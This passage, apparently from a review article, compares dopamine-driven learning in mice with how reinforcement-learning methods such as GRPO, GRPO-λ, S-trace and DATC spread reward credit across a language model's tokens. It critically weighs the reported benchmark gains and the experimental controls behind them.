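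A fixed decaying trace does not explain this pattern. The delay from tone to water was the same in every group, so the same fraction of the tone's trace would remain when the water arrived. A trace with a time constant of a second or two would also have disappeared well before the next trial, even in the 30-second group. The animals should therefore have learned about the same amount from each pairing. A three-factor rule could still fit the results if the learning rate or the dopamine signal grew in proportion to the time between trials, but the trace would not explain that growth.

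Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the advantage of long waits. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials but received only six trials a day still learned slowly, so the advantage did not come from fewer trials per day. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no difference. When other tones filled the ten-minute waits, the mice still learned quickly.

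The time between rewards seems to matter more than the time between tones. One group of mice heard a tone every minute but received sugar water after only half the tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice rewarded after every tone. But two of the ten never began to lick in anticipation, and the others licked less than the mice rewarded after every tone.

Burke and colleagues also fitted a temporal-difference model to the data, but the usual version fitted badly. When they added a learning rate that rose with the interval between rewards, the model came close to matching the behaviour, but it still predicted that longer waits would require longer training. They consider this addition ad hoc because temporal-difference learning updates at every moment and provides no reason to scale its learning rate this way.

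The same research group found that spacing affects dopamine in a learned task too. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water. Their dopamine climbed steadily on the way to the reward only when the trials were close together, although they reached a similar speed when the trials were further apart.

### Can a reward erase an old memory?

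ANCCR differs most from a fixed trace in how it treats rewards that come long after a cue. Under a three-factor rule, today's reward shouldn't change what a mouse learned about a tone it last heard two days ago, because the trace has long since decayed. In ANCCR, the reward can change that learning, because every reward without the tone is evidence that the tone doesn't usually come before rewards.

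Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested this in a 2026 preprint from the same group, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar water for five days, until they stopped responding to it. In the following sessions, they heard only tone B, which was still followed by sugar water half the time. When tone A was rewarded again, these mice relearned it significantly more slowly than tone B. Other mice also heard tone A without sugar water but received no rewards after tone B before tone A was rewarded again. They relearned tone A within a few trials.

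In a related group of mice, the experimenters suppressed dopamine cells for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. These mice still drank the sugar water, but they relearned tone A quickly, as if the rewards had not erased the memory. This supports the idea that dopamine contributes to the erasure. But slow relearning is only indirect evidence that a memory was erased, and an independent lab still needs to replicate the result.

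The main published reply to ANCCR, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), came before these experiments. In it, mice learned to expect a reward after a cue and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and that cue triggered less dopamine. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither response changed.

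Qian and colleagues argue that this contradicts ANCCR, since in both cases the original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards. They could explain the results with temporal-difference learning if the model also learned to predict reward between trials. Unannounced rewards raise that prediction, so the original cue adds less to it. A separate cue predicts the announced rewards, so the prediction between trials stays low.

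In a 2026 preprint, Jeong and colleagues report that several models that learn from prediction errors, including a neural network that learns the structure of a task, failed to reproduce the memory erasure. This does not settle the question, because their mice had stopped getting rewards after tone A, while Qian's original cue continued to predict one. A model would have to explain both results, and so far each group's preferred model has trouble explaining at least some of the other group's data.

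Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from animals that learned what a cue predicts, so it may not apply to learning which action to repeat. Tang's two-action experiment provides limited evidence on this. If every burst produced the same amount of learning, mice that initially triggered the laser more often should have learned in fewer sessions. Tang and colleagues found no such relationship. This fits the interval rule, under which frequent bursts would each produce less learning, but with only about 15 mice, the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship.

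## What do language models learn when every token gets the same credit?

The mice in Tang's experiment at first made many movements more often, then later kept mainly the one that triggered dopamine. Language models trained with uniform outcome credit also change at only a small share of tokens, many of them where the model had been uncertain. Training often strengthens useful reasoning there, but it can also strengthen an existing habit. With few answers per problem, it can weaken correct steps.

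### Where the changes land

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how undecided a model was at each token by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. A 99-to-1 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.06, and an even choice has 0.69.

Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, as it worked on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens, which they call forks, were often words that begin or redirect a piece of reasoning, such as "suppose", "since" and "however". The most certain ones mainly completed words, formulas or lines of code. Making the model's choices more random at the forks improved its scores, while doing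 the same at the other tokens could produce nonsense.

They then used the DAPO recipe to train two versions of each of three models. One version learned from every token, and the other learned only from the most uncertain fifth of tokens in each batch. In both versions, each token used for training received its answer's usual advantage.

| Model | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, uncertain fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, uncertain fifth |
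|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training Qwen3-8B only on the other four-fifths gave much worse results than training it on all tokens.

The softmax formula explains part of this. Suppose an answer contains 2,000 choices between two tokens, 400 of them even and 1,600 at 99 to 1. The score at each choice has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0099 for a 99-to-1 choice. The even choices therefore contribute 100 to the total variance and the others about 16, so ignoring the confident tokens removes little that the model could have learned from.

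It also removes little noise, so a less noisy update probably doesn't explain the gains in the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models explored more, because their average entropy stayed higher during training. The largest gain, 11 percentage points on AIME, is only about three problems, since AIME has 30 problems a year. Wang and colleagues averaged over 16 answers to each problem, but that doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

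### Before and after training

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after training. The team computed both models' next-token probabilities at every position in the trained model's answers to AIME 2024 problems. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap at all.

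The difference was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98 per cent after SimpleRL, a more restrictive GRPO recipe. The changes were larger on average near the start of an answer, and rose slightly again near the end. Most of them shifted probability between tokens that were already plausible under the original model. Supervised training on written answers changed many more positions.

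SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain predictions, but DAPO also overturned some confident ones. This can happen because an unlikely token gets a large update if it appears in a correct answer, and DAPO's higher clipping limit lets the token's probability rise further. On a smaller model, the higher of two clipping limits led to more changes to confident predictions.

To see whether the changed tokens mattered, the Qwen Pilot Team let the original model write answers but replaced a few of its tokens with the trained model's choices. As the number of replacements grew, the original model's accuracy approached the trained model's. Giving the trained model a similarly small number of the original model's tokens removed its advantage. The small number of replacements is the informative result, because any two models that agree almost everywhere will behave alike once one copies the other where they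 disagree. The experiment doesn't show that uniform credit found the best places to change.

A token can also be uncertain without being important. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He and colleagues took 400 finished answers and recomputed the probability of each token after telling the model that the solution was brilliant and correct, or terrible and wrong. The probabilities of words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But" changed most, while those of digits and mathematical operators hardly changed. Praise and criticism shifted the probability in the same direction for 91 to 96 per cent of the tokens that changed noticeably under both.

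Wang and colleagues treat many of these connecting words as forks, but He and colleagues regard them as easy to substitute and less important than the problem-specific content. Both can be right about different occurrences. A model may give similar probabilities to "So" and "Therefore" when either would lead to the same next line, or to "Therefore" and "Wait" when "Wait" would lead it to check its work. Entropy can be high in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a different word would have changed the answer.

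### Can random rewards improve a model?

Uniform credit is supposed to separate useful tokens from useless ones through the link between tokens and reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed that link and still found large gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues reported these gains over a starting score of about 49 per cent:

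| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| The requested format | 13.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B, from other developers, did not improve in this way with the random or incorrect rewards.

The improvement from random rewards is the hardest to explain because the true gradient is zero, as in the tests by Oertell and colleagues. Something must push the weights in the same direction each time to produce a consistent improvement.

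*Spurious Rewards* attributes that push to clipping. With the usual limits, the probability of a token that starts at 0.9 can never rise far enough for clipping to stop its credit, but clipping stops its blame once the probability falls to 0.72. Random rewards therefore make the token more likely on average.

For a token with a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.012 and 0.008. Its log-odds must rise by 0.18 to reach the upper limit but fall by 0.23 to reach the lower one. Credit therefore stops having an effect slightly sooner than blame, and the rare token tends to become rarer. DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 increases the required rise to 0.25, which reverses this second effect. Neither effect occurs when the trainer makes only one update per batch.

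Clipping would thus strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run it. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the share of its answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent, even with spurious rewards. If answers with code are more often correct, making them more common raises the average score. The same bias wouldn't raise the score of a model whose common habits don't help it, which could explain why the model families responded differently.

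The change in style can't easily explain the whole gain, however. If 25 to 30 per cent of answers switched to code, about 70 to 85 per cent of those would have had to go from wrong to right to produce a 21-point gain. Some of the gain probably came from other changes, such as better formatting. That could also help explain why rewarding an incorrect answer worked, since even that reward requires the model to finish with a readable result.

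### Challenges to the random-reward result

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores for the same models, and found discrepancies. If a poor prompt makes the original model look worse than it is, training can seem to add reasoning ability when it has only taught the model to use the requested answer format. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math, rewarding that format alone produced nearly half the gain that came from rewarding correct answers.

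*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's scores partly measured recall, because the model had seen many of the popular benchmark problems before this training began. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, only accurate rewards gave consistent improvements. Rewards given with probability 0.5 whatever the answer, and rewards given only for incorrect solutions, did not.

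*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes the memory explanation further and claims to have located the layers of Qwen2.5 through which spurious rewards bring out memorised answers. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Learning to format answers, or to use a more reliable method, would produce the same change.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) re-examines clipping and finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy and don't extract useful information from the reward. Lower entropy alone can't replace a real reward, because a model can become more certain of a poor solution as easily as of a good one.

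The clipping and memory explanations are compatible. A memorised solution is likely to be one of the model's more probable answers, so a bias towards probable tokens would make the model produce it more often. We can therefore infer little from the benchmark gains in Qwen2.5-Math about what models learn from uniform credit in general. The gains do show that a rising score, especially on a public test, is weak evidence that a model learned anything from the reward.

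### How a style can spread with a good method

A style can also spread when the rewards are accurate. Suppose a model opens 65 per cent of its answers with "Let me write some code", and these succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the rest. The opening gets positive credit on average because, as the model currently behaves, answers that begin this way succeed more often. This happens even if the code doesn't help and the answers succeed because of the careful step-by-step work that usually follows it. The model could have learned to do the careful work without the code, but the update strengthens both.

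If the decorative phrase instead comes after the decisive step, credit and blame for it cancel over many answers, even if it is common in correct ones, because the answer's chance of success no longer depends on it. The phrase can still spread by chance or because it shares weights with something useful. Uniform credit is therefore most likely to spread an incidental style when it appears in an opening that the model usually follows with a better method. Similarly, Tang's mice did more of the actions that usually came before the target.

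### Blame for correct steps

Wrong answers often contain a good deal of correct reasoning, and uniform credit penalises all of it. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined the effect one question at a time in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For each question, they generated eight answers, made a single GRPO update and measured whether the correct answers in the group had become more likely. They then restored the original weights.

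Training barely raised the probability of the correct answers to some questions, and lowered it for others. When Deng and colleagues trained only on the correct answers, without penalizing the wrong ones, the gains were usually much larger. They call these small gains and losses lazy likelihood displacement, and found them mainly where the wrong answers were nearly right or gave the correct result in the wrong format.

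In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then tried to find which were odd. But its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it left out 29 and counted eight numbers instead of nine. The tokens most likely to damage the correct answers when penalized included "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which belonged to the valid part of the reasoning and also appeared in the correct answer.

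This happens because the scores overlap, as Cheng and colleagues described, so blame for a word in a wrong answer can undo credit for the same word in a correct one. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use a search tool. The damage is greater when the wrong answers resemble the correct ones, or when the model had assigned the wrong answers a low probability.

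However, the problem comes more from sampling so few answers than from penalizing the wrong ones. An answer's score, the gradient of its log-probability, averages zero over everything the model might write. The average score of the wrong answers therefore points in the opposite direction to that of the correct ones, so moving away from the wrong answers means moving towards the correct ones. A small enough step along the exact gradient always makes a correct answer to that question more likely. But in a group of eight sampled answers, shared phrases can make the two averages point in similar directions, and penalizing the wrong answers can then make the correct ones less likely.

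Removing the penalty for wrong answers altogether didn't help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO and 39.8 per cent after training only on correct answers. Deng and colleagues raised the average to 41.9 per cent by reducing the penalty only on the tokens where it most lowered the probability of correct answers.

In five comparisons, this adjustment improved on GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came entirely from solving five more problems on a 40-problem benchmark. The model's average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly. The evidence that uniform blame can lower the probability of correct answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that correcting it makes models much better.

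### A good step before a bad tool call

Misplaced blame is easier to see when a model uses tools, because each tool call separates the parts of the answer before and after it. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The model could write code to crop or enlarge part of an image and then continue reasoning from the result.

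Sometimes the model worked out the correct answer, then asked for a crop that misled it into giving a wrong one. Ordinary GRPO then penalises the correct reasoning as well as the crop. It also rewards a useless crop whenever the final answer is correct.

Feng and colleagues detected these cases by making the model give a short answer just before the tool call and another after it had considered the result. If the first answer was correct and the second was wrong, they applied the final-answer penalty only to the code and what followed. If both were correct, they gave the final-answer credit to the earlier reasoning and withheld it from the tool call.

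Ordinary GRPO can also separate correct reasoning from a misleading crop if the group includes answers that share the reasoning but not the crop. Suppose all eight answers begin with the same correct reasoning, then four use a misleading crop and fail while the other four answer directly and succeed. The shared reasoning gets 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, and the decision to crop gets −0.5 in each of the four failures. But suppose all eight answers use a crop, four again succeed, and the correct reasoning happens to precede misleading crops in three failures and a harmless crop in only one success. The reasoning then gets 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, so the model becomes less likely to reason that way even though the reasoning was correct every time.

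When Feng and colleagues applied the final-answer advantage to every token instead, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 70.0 per cent. This change removed all their exceptions at once, including the one that withheld credit from unnecessary crops, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from protecting good reasoning.

### Does each update have only two directions?

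Mishra and colleagues claim that uniform credit also limits how much a model can learn from each group. For each answer in a group, they recorded its contribution to the gradient in certain layers of the network. They put these contributions into a matrix with one row per answer and calculated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

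The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the rows extend in each independent direction. The effective rank is 4 if four directions are equally strong and close to 1 if one dominates. The measured effective rank was about 2 for groups of two, four and eight answers. Mishra and colleagues conclude that larger groups refine these two directions but don't add new ones.

The evidence comes from three training runs for each group size, all using one model, Nemotron-4B, and one dataset of school-level math problems, GSM8K. A group of two can't have a rank above 2, so only the groups of four and eight test the claim.

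The low rank may also have little to do with giving every token the same credit. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and the summed scores of the eight answers are equally large and point in unrelated directions. The effective rank is then 3.5 instead of 8 because the wrong answer has seven times the weight of each correct one. Answers to the same problem also tend to be similar, which lowers the rank further. A method that gave each token its own advantage would still produce one row per answer, and Mishra and colleagues didn't measure the rank for such a method.

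Training adds the rows of the matrix together, so each group's update moves the weights in a single overall direction, whether the matrix has rank 2 or any other rank. Updates for other problems can point in different directions, so the weights can move in many directions over thousands of updates. In the same experiments, models trained with larger groups learned faster, although the rank was similar. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to better estimates of the direction that separates correct from wrong answers.

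They also suggest that uniform credit teaches models to reproduce whole solution templates but not to recombine the steps. That is plausible when a model sees only a few similar answers to each problem, but the rank measurements don't test it. A direct test would be to train one model with uniform credit and another with step-level credit, then give both models problems that require familiar steps in a new order.

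## Do language models learn better when credit is uneven?

Language models learn better with uneven credit in most published tests, usually by a few percentage points. But the tests rarely show that better-placed credit caused the gain. Papers report similar improvements from methods that shift credit in opposite directions, and several comparisons also change something other than credit.

### How far back does a fading reward reach?

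A trainer can make credit uneven by letting it fade with distance from the reward, as it does at a synapse. PPO usually computes a token's advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), where the parameter $\lambda$ controls this fading. GAE adds up the temporal-difference errors from that token onwards, and with the usual discount of 1, each error counts $\lambda$ times as much as the one before it.

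Suppose the critic estimates the chance of a correct answer at 0.3 before a token, 0.7 after it and 0.6 after the second token, and a third token completes a correct answer. The three prediction errors are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.4. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token gets only its own error, +0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets the sum of all three, +0.7, which equals the reward of 1 minus the initial prediction of 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gets 0.4 − 0.05 + 0.1 = +0.45. A low $\lambda$ therefore makes the credit more sensitive to the critic's mistakes, while a high one makes it more sensitive to noise in the outcome. Parthasarathi and colleagues describe this trade-off correctly in their main text but mistakenly reverse it in their appendix.

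If the critic has learned nothing and always predicts $b$, the only error is $R - b$ at the last token, and a token $d$ steps earlier gets $\lambda^d (R-b)$. In a 2,000-token answer, these fractions of the final error reach earlier tokens:

| λ | 20 tokens back | 100 tokens back | 500 tokens back | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
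| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a decay factor of 0.95 per token, about 95 per cent of the credit goes to the last 60 tokens, where the model is usually just writing out its result.

A good critic would solve this by producing an error at the decisive step. But the critic's own training signal may fade in the same way. In the version of PPO that Parthasarathi and colleagues describe, the critic's target at each token is its current prediction plus the GAE advantage. At 100 tokens from the end, that target is only 0.6 per cent of the way from $b$ to the actual outcome, so the prediction there can hardly improve until later predictions have. A trainer can avoid this by setting $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and using a lower value for the policy. The outcome then reaches every token's target, although the targets are noisy.

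### A trace that favours early tokens

GRPO-λ, Parthasarathi and colleagues' method for adding an eligibility trace to GRPO, has no critic. It applies the whole answer's advantage at every token, as if the reward arrived again at each position.

This reverses the effect of fading. A token $d$ steps before the end now gets credit from its own position and from each of the $d$ positions after it. Before clipping, its total weight is

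$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^d = \frac{1-\lambda^{d+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

With a decay of 0.99, an answer of 256 tokens gets these weights:

| Tokens before the last | Uniform credit | Trace with one reward at the end | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.82 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 64 |
| 255 (first token) | 1 | 0.08 | 92 |

In longer answers, the first token's weight approaches 100. GRPO-λ therefore gives the most credit to the start of the answer, unlike a synaptic trace, which favors the most recent event. To copy this rule, the thirsty mouse would need a burst of dopamine at every moment between the lever push and the water, each matching a reward that hasn't come yet. A computer can apply the rule because it calculates the update after the answer is complete.

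Clipping changes these weights because GRPO-λ clips a combined ratio at each position, which includes the faded changes in all the earlier tokens. If every token becomes 1 per cent more likely, the combined ratio passes the usual limit of 1.2 after about 20 tokens. A position beyond the limit stops contributing credit to its own token and to every token before it. Mou and colleagues found that GRPO-λ clipped more tokens than GRPO throughout training.

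Parthasarathi and colleagues call the ordinary fading trace "recent". They also tried a trace called "both", in which a token keeps a high weight if it is close to the current position or the start of the answer. They intended early tokens to count as much as late ones, but the rule adds up credit from every position, so the first of 256 tokens gets a total weight of 256 and the last gets 1.

### What did GRPO-λ improve?

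Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on four sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. These are the average scores, in per cent, for GRPO and for GRPO-λ with the "recent" trace:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 3 billion | 14.2 | 20.0 |
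| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The abstract reports a gain of 4.5 points for the largest model, but this is from the training set that produced its largest gain. The model's average gain across all four training sets is 2.2 points. With a decay of 0.99, GRPO-λ scored higher in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and training set, though two of those gains were only 0.1 point. The largest loss was 6 points, for the smaller DeepSeek-Qwen model trained on GSM8K.

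The appendix contains a simpler "weight" version, which multiplies each token's GRPO credit by a number that depends on its position. The pseudocode sets this number to 1 for the first token and increases it towards 100 for later ones. Mou and colleagues, however, describe the weight version with a formula that gives early tokens more credit. If the pseudocode is right, the two versions of GRPO-λ skew credit in opposite directions.

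Yet with a decay of 0.99 and the "recent" trace, the trace and weight versions performed almost equally well. On the two smallest models, the trace version averaged 34.8 and 36.7 per cent and the weight version 34.2 and 36.2, all higher than GRPO. This similarity is hard to explain if the gain came from giving more credit to the right tokens. With a decay of 0.98, however, the weight version fell below GRPO on both models, so it may matter which tokens get more credit, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

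The comparison with GRPO also changes more than the trace. To keep training stable, Parthasarathi and colleagues raise any advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, and they list this limit only among the settings for GRPO-λ. When one of eight answers is correct, the limit shrinks the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers only from 3.02 to 2.75. When seven are correct, it shrinks the gap from 3.02 to 0.48, so the model learns much less from problems it usually solves, regardless of the trace.

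The experiments also capped training answers at 256 tokens for the three smaller models and 768 for the largest. They therefore don't show how the rule would work in answers of several thousand tokens, where it is harder to work out which step mattered.

### Does a selective trace work better?

Mou and colleagues tested GRPO-λ without the limit on negative advantages and then proposed their own method, Selective Successor Eligibility Traces (S-trace). S-trace clips each position according to its own token's ratio rather than a combined ratio, so a token that loses its own credit to clipping can still get credit from later positions that remain within the limits. Only the most uncertain fifth of tokens in each answer can receive credit from later positions, but every token keeps its ordinary GRPO credit unless clipping removes it.

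S-trace uses a decay of 0.9. Without clipping, a selected token well before the end gets its own credit plus 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or about 10 in total, while an unselected token gets 1. The extra credit nearly reaches its full size within a few dozen tokens, so a selected token at position 100 of a 2,000-token answer gets about the same weight as one at position 1,500. Since every position carries the same advantage, the trace adds no information about when the decisive step happened. S-trace mostly just gives uncertain tokens about ten times the credit of the others.

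Mou and colleagues measured pass@16, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. S-trace beat GRPO by 1.80 points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 6.17 on Qwen3-4B. It beat the trace version of GRPO-λ by 2.32 and 0.87 points, respectively. That version therefore scored about 0.5 points below GRPO on the smaller model and 5.3 points above it on the larger one.

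A third model, Qwen3-8B, gave mixed results on three harder benchmarks:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.6 | 41.8 | 28.5 | 46.6 |
| GRPO-λ, decay 0.9 | 57.9 | 46.8 | 31.1 | 45.3 |
| S-trace | 58.6 | 56.6 | 32.5 | 49.2 |

S-trace was 11 points worse than GRPO on one year's AIME and 15 points better on the next. The two exams are similar in style and have only 30 problems each, so the 2.6-point average gain is weak evidence. GRPO-λ did worse than GRPO on two of the three model sizes, which suggests that its original gains depended partly on the limit on negative advantages or other training details.

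There is better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The 4-billion-weight model averaged 61.1 per cent when the extra credit went to randomly chosen tokens, compared with 64.7 when it went to the uncertain ones and 58.5 with GRPO. So more than half of the gain over GRPO depended on which tokens got the credit. The random version also beat GRPO, perhaps because the extra credit made the updates larger.

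When Mou and colleagues gave the extra credit to every token, training became unstable. The gradient's size reached 27.8 with a decay of 0.99 and 3.2 with 0.9, compared with 2.5 for the selective version. Among the versions that credited every token, a decay of 0.9 did better on both AIME exams than 0.8 or 0.7. They take this as evidence that long-range credit helps. But raising the decay from 0.7 to 0.9 also triples an early token's weight, from 3.3 to 10, so larger updates could explain the result.

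### Measuring what a step contributed

Position and uncertainty are only rough guides to whether a token helped. A trainer can measure a step's contribution more directly by having the model finish the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The difference in success rates is the step's advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues built this into PPO in 2024 as VinePPO, which uses these continuations in place of a critic.

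Parthasarathi and colleagues note that this takes much more computation. Suppose a 2,000-token answer has 20 steps, and the trainer generates nine continuations, averaging 1,000 tokens, from the start of each step. Scoring one answer then takes 180,000 extra tokens. Nine continuations still give only a rough estimate. If a step raises the true chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, the measured rise would typically be off by about 0.2.

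A process reward model avoids generating continuations during training by predicting a score for each step, but it must first be trained, usually on labelled steps or on continuations generated in advance. Mou and colleagues summarize a 2025 theory by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie as suggesting that step-by-step supervision has no statistical advantage over outcomes. The coin-flip task shows how this could be true even though GRPO learns slowly. A learner that kept a full record of its flips could rule out about half of the remaining candidates after each trial, so 20 outcomes would almost certainly identify the decisive flip among 1,000. Uniform credit needs far more outcomes when the flips share a weight. Outcomes can therefore contain enough information even when a training rule uses it inefficiently, and step scores could still speed up that rule.

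### Splitting a score among its tokens

Even a step score covers dozens of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, split it by asking how much the score would change if a blank token replaced each real one. Running the reward model once for every replacement would be slow, so they estimate all the changes from a single gradient calculation. For a token with embedding $e_i$ (the list of numbers that represents it inside the reward model) and a blank with embedding $e_\varnothing$, the estimated influence is

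$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

If step $s$ has the score $R_s$, each of its tokens gets the reward

$$R_s + 0.5\,w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

which the method, called P2T, adds to the token's GRPO advantage.

Compared with GRPO, P2T raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0 to 53.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 26.4 to 35.8 per cent for a 3-billion-weight Llama model. But the GRPO models learned only from final answers, while the P2T models also had a process reward model. The token-level part of the reward is small. In a 50-token step, the shares $w_i$ average 1/50, so splitting the score adds only 1 per cent on average to each token's step reward. A token with a fifth of the influence would get 10 per cent more. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the step scores.

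P2T also does not account for whether a token's influence was good or bad. In a step with a positive score, a token that lowered the score gets extra credit if its influence was large. Wu and colleagues tried a version that took the sign into account, but it did worse. They suggest that the positive and negative parts were out of balance.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, also use a reward model's gradient, but they take account of what the update will do to the token. Their method, DATC, estimates how the reward would change if the chosen token became more likely at the expense of its alternatives. If this estimate is $d_t$ and the answer's advantage is $A$, then $A d_t$ predicts whether the GRPO update at that token will raise or lower the reward. In an answer of $T$ tokens, DATC gives token $t$ the weight

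$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}}$$

The average weight is always 1, so the method moves credit between tokens without changing the total. The setting $\tau$ controls how concentrated the credit is. In a four-token answer where $A d_t/\tau$ is 0 for three tokens and 1.1 for the fourth, the weights are about 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 2. In the main experiments, no token could get more than four times its normal credit.

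In one training example, the model wrote "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece". The response had a positive advantage, and "accurately" got a particularly high weight. In a response with a negative advantage, the model answered a riddle with "Google" without enough evidence, and "Google" got a higher weight, which increased its penalty.

Hu and colleagues tested DATC on general instructions, with a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On AlpacaEval, which reports how often a model's answers beat reference answers, Qwen3-14B-Base won 49.6 per cent of comparisons after DATC and 37.4 per cent after GRPO. For the version already trained to follow instructions, the figures were 73.7 and 72.8 per cent, a smaller difference than the variation between DATC training runs.

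They also ran a control that most other studies lack, in which they shuffled each answer's DATC weights among its tokens. The win rate fell to 32.6 per cent, below GRPO. Equally uneven credit in the wrong places therefore did slightly worse than uniform credit, which is good evidence that placement mattered in this experiment. P2T, which they adapted to the same reward model, scored 36.4 per cent, about the same as GRPO. That fits the suspicion that much of P2T's gain on mathematics came from the step scores.

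DATC can't be applied directly to a program that checks a final answer, because the program has no gradient with respect to individual tokens. DATC would need a trained reward model, and the credit it assigns would only be as reliable as that model.

### More credit or less for "Wait"?

He et al. found that praise and criticism most changed the probabilities of words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and they built a method on that result. If either praise or criticism shifts a token's probability by more than a threshold, the method reduces that token's credit by up to a fifth. It then rescales all the credit weights so that their average is 1 again.

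The method changes credit only slightly. About 16 per cent of tokens are above the threshold. Even if all of them lost a full fifth of their weight, they would have weights of 0.83 after rescaling, and the other tokens would have weights of 1.03. Yet on five competition benchmarks, the method reportedly beat GRPO by an average of 4.7 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points on Qwen3-4B. On the smaller model, GRPO improved on the untrained model by only 1.3 points. Gains this large from such a small change need independent confirmation.

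The control experiments make the explanation less certain. When He and colleagues gave the sensitive tokens up to a fifth more credit instead of less, the model still did better than GRPO, though not as well as when they reduced the credit. If those tokens should get less credit than the rest, giving them more should have made the model worse. When the researchers reduced the credit by up to 50 or 100 per cent, training collapsed and the model's reward fell almost to zero. The connecting words seem to need some credit to keep the text coherent, even if they contain little information about the problem.

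S-trace gives more credit to uncertain tokens, many of which are connecting words. The two groups aren't identical, and the experiments used different training settings, so both methods could be assigning credit correctly to the tokens they select. But neither set of results shows whether "Wait" should get more or less credit in a given answer.

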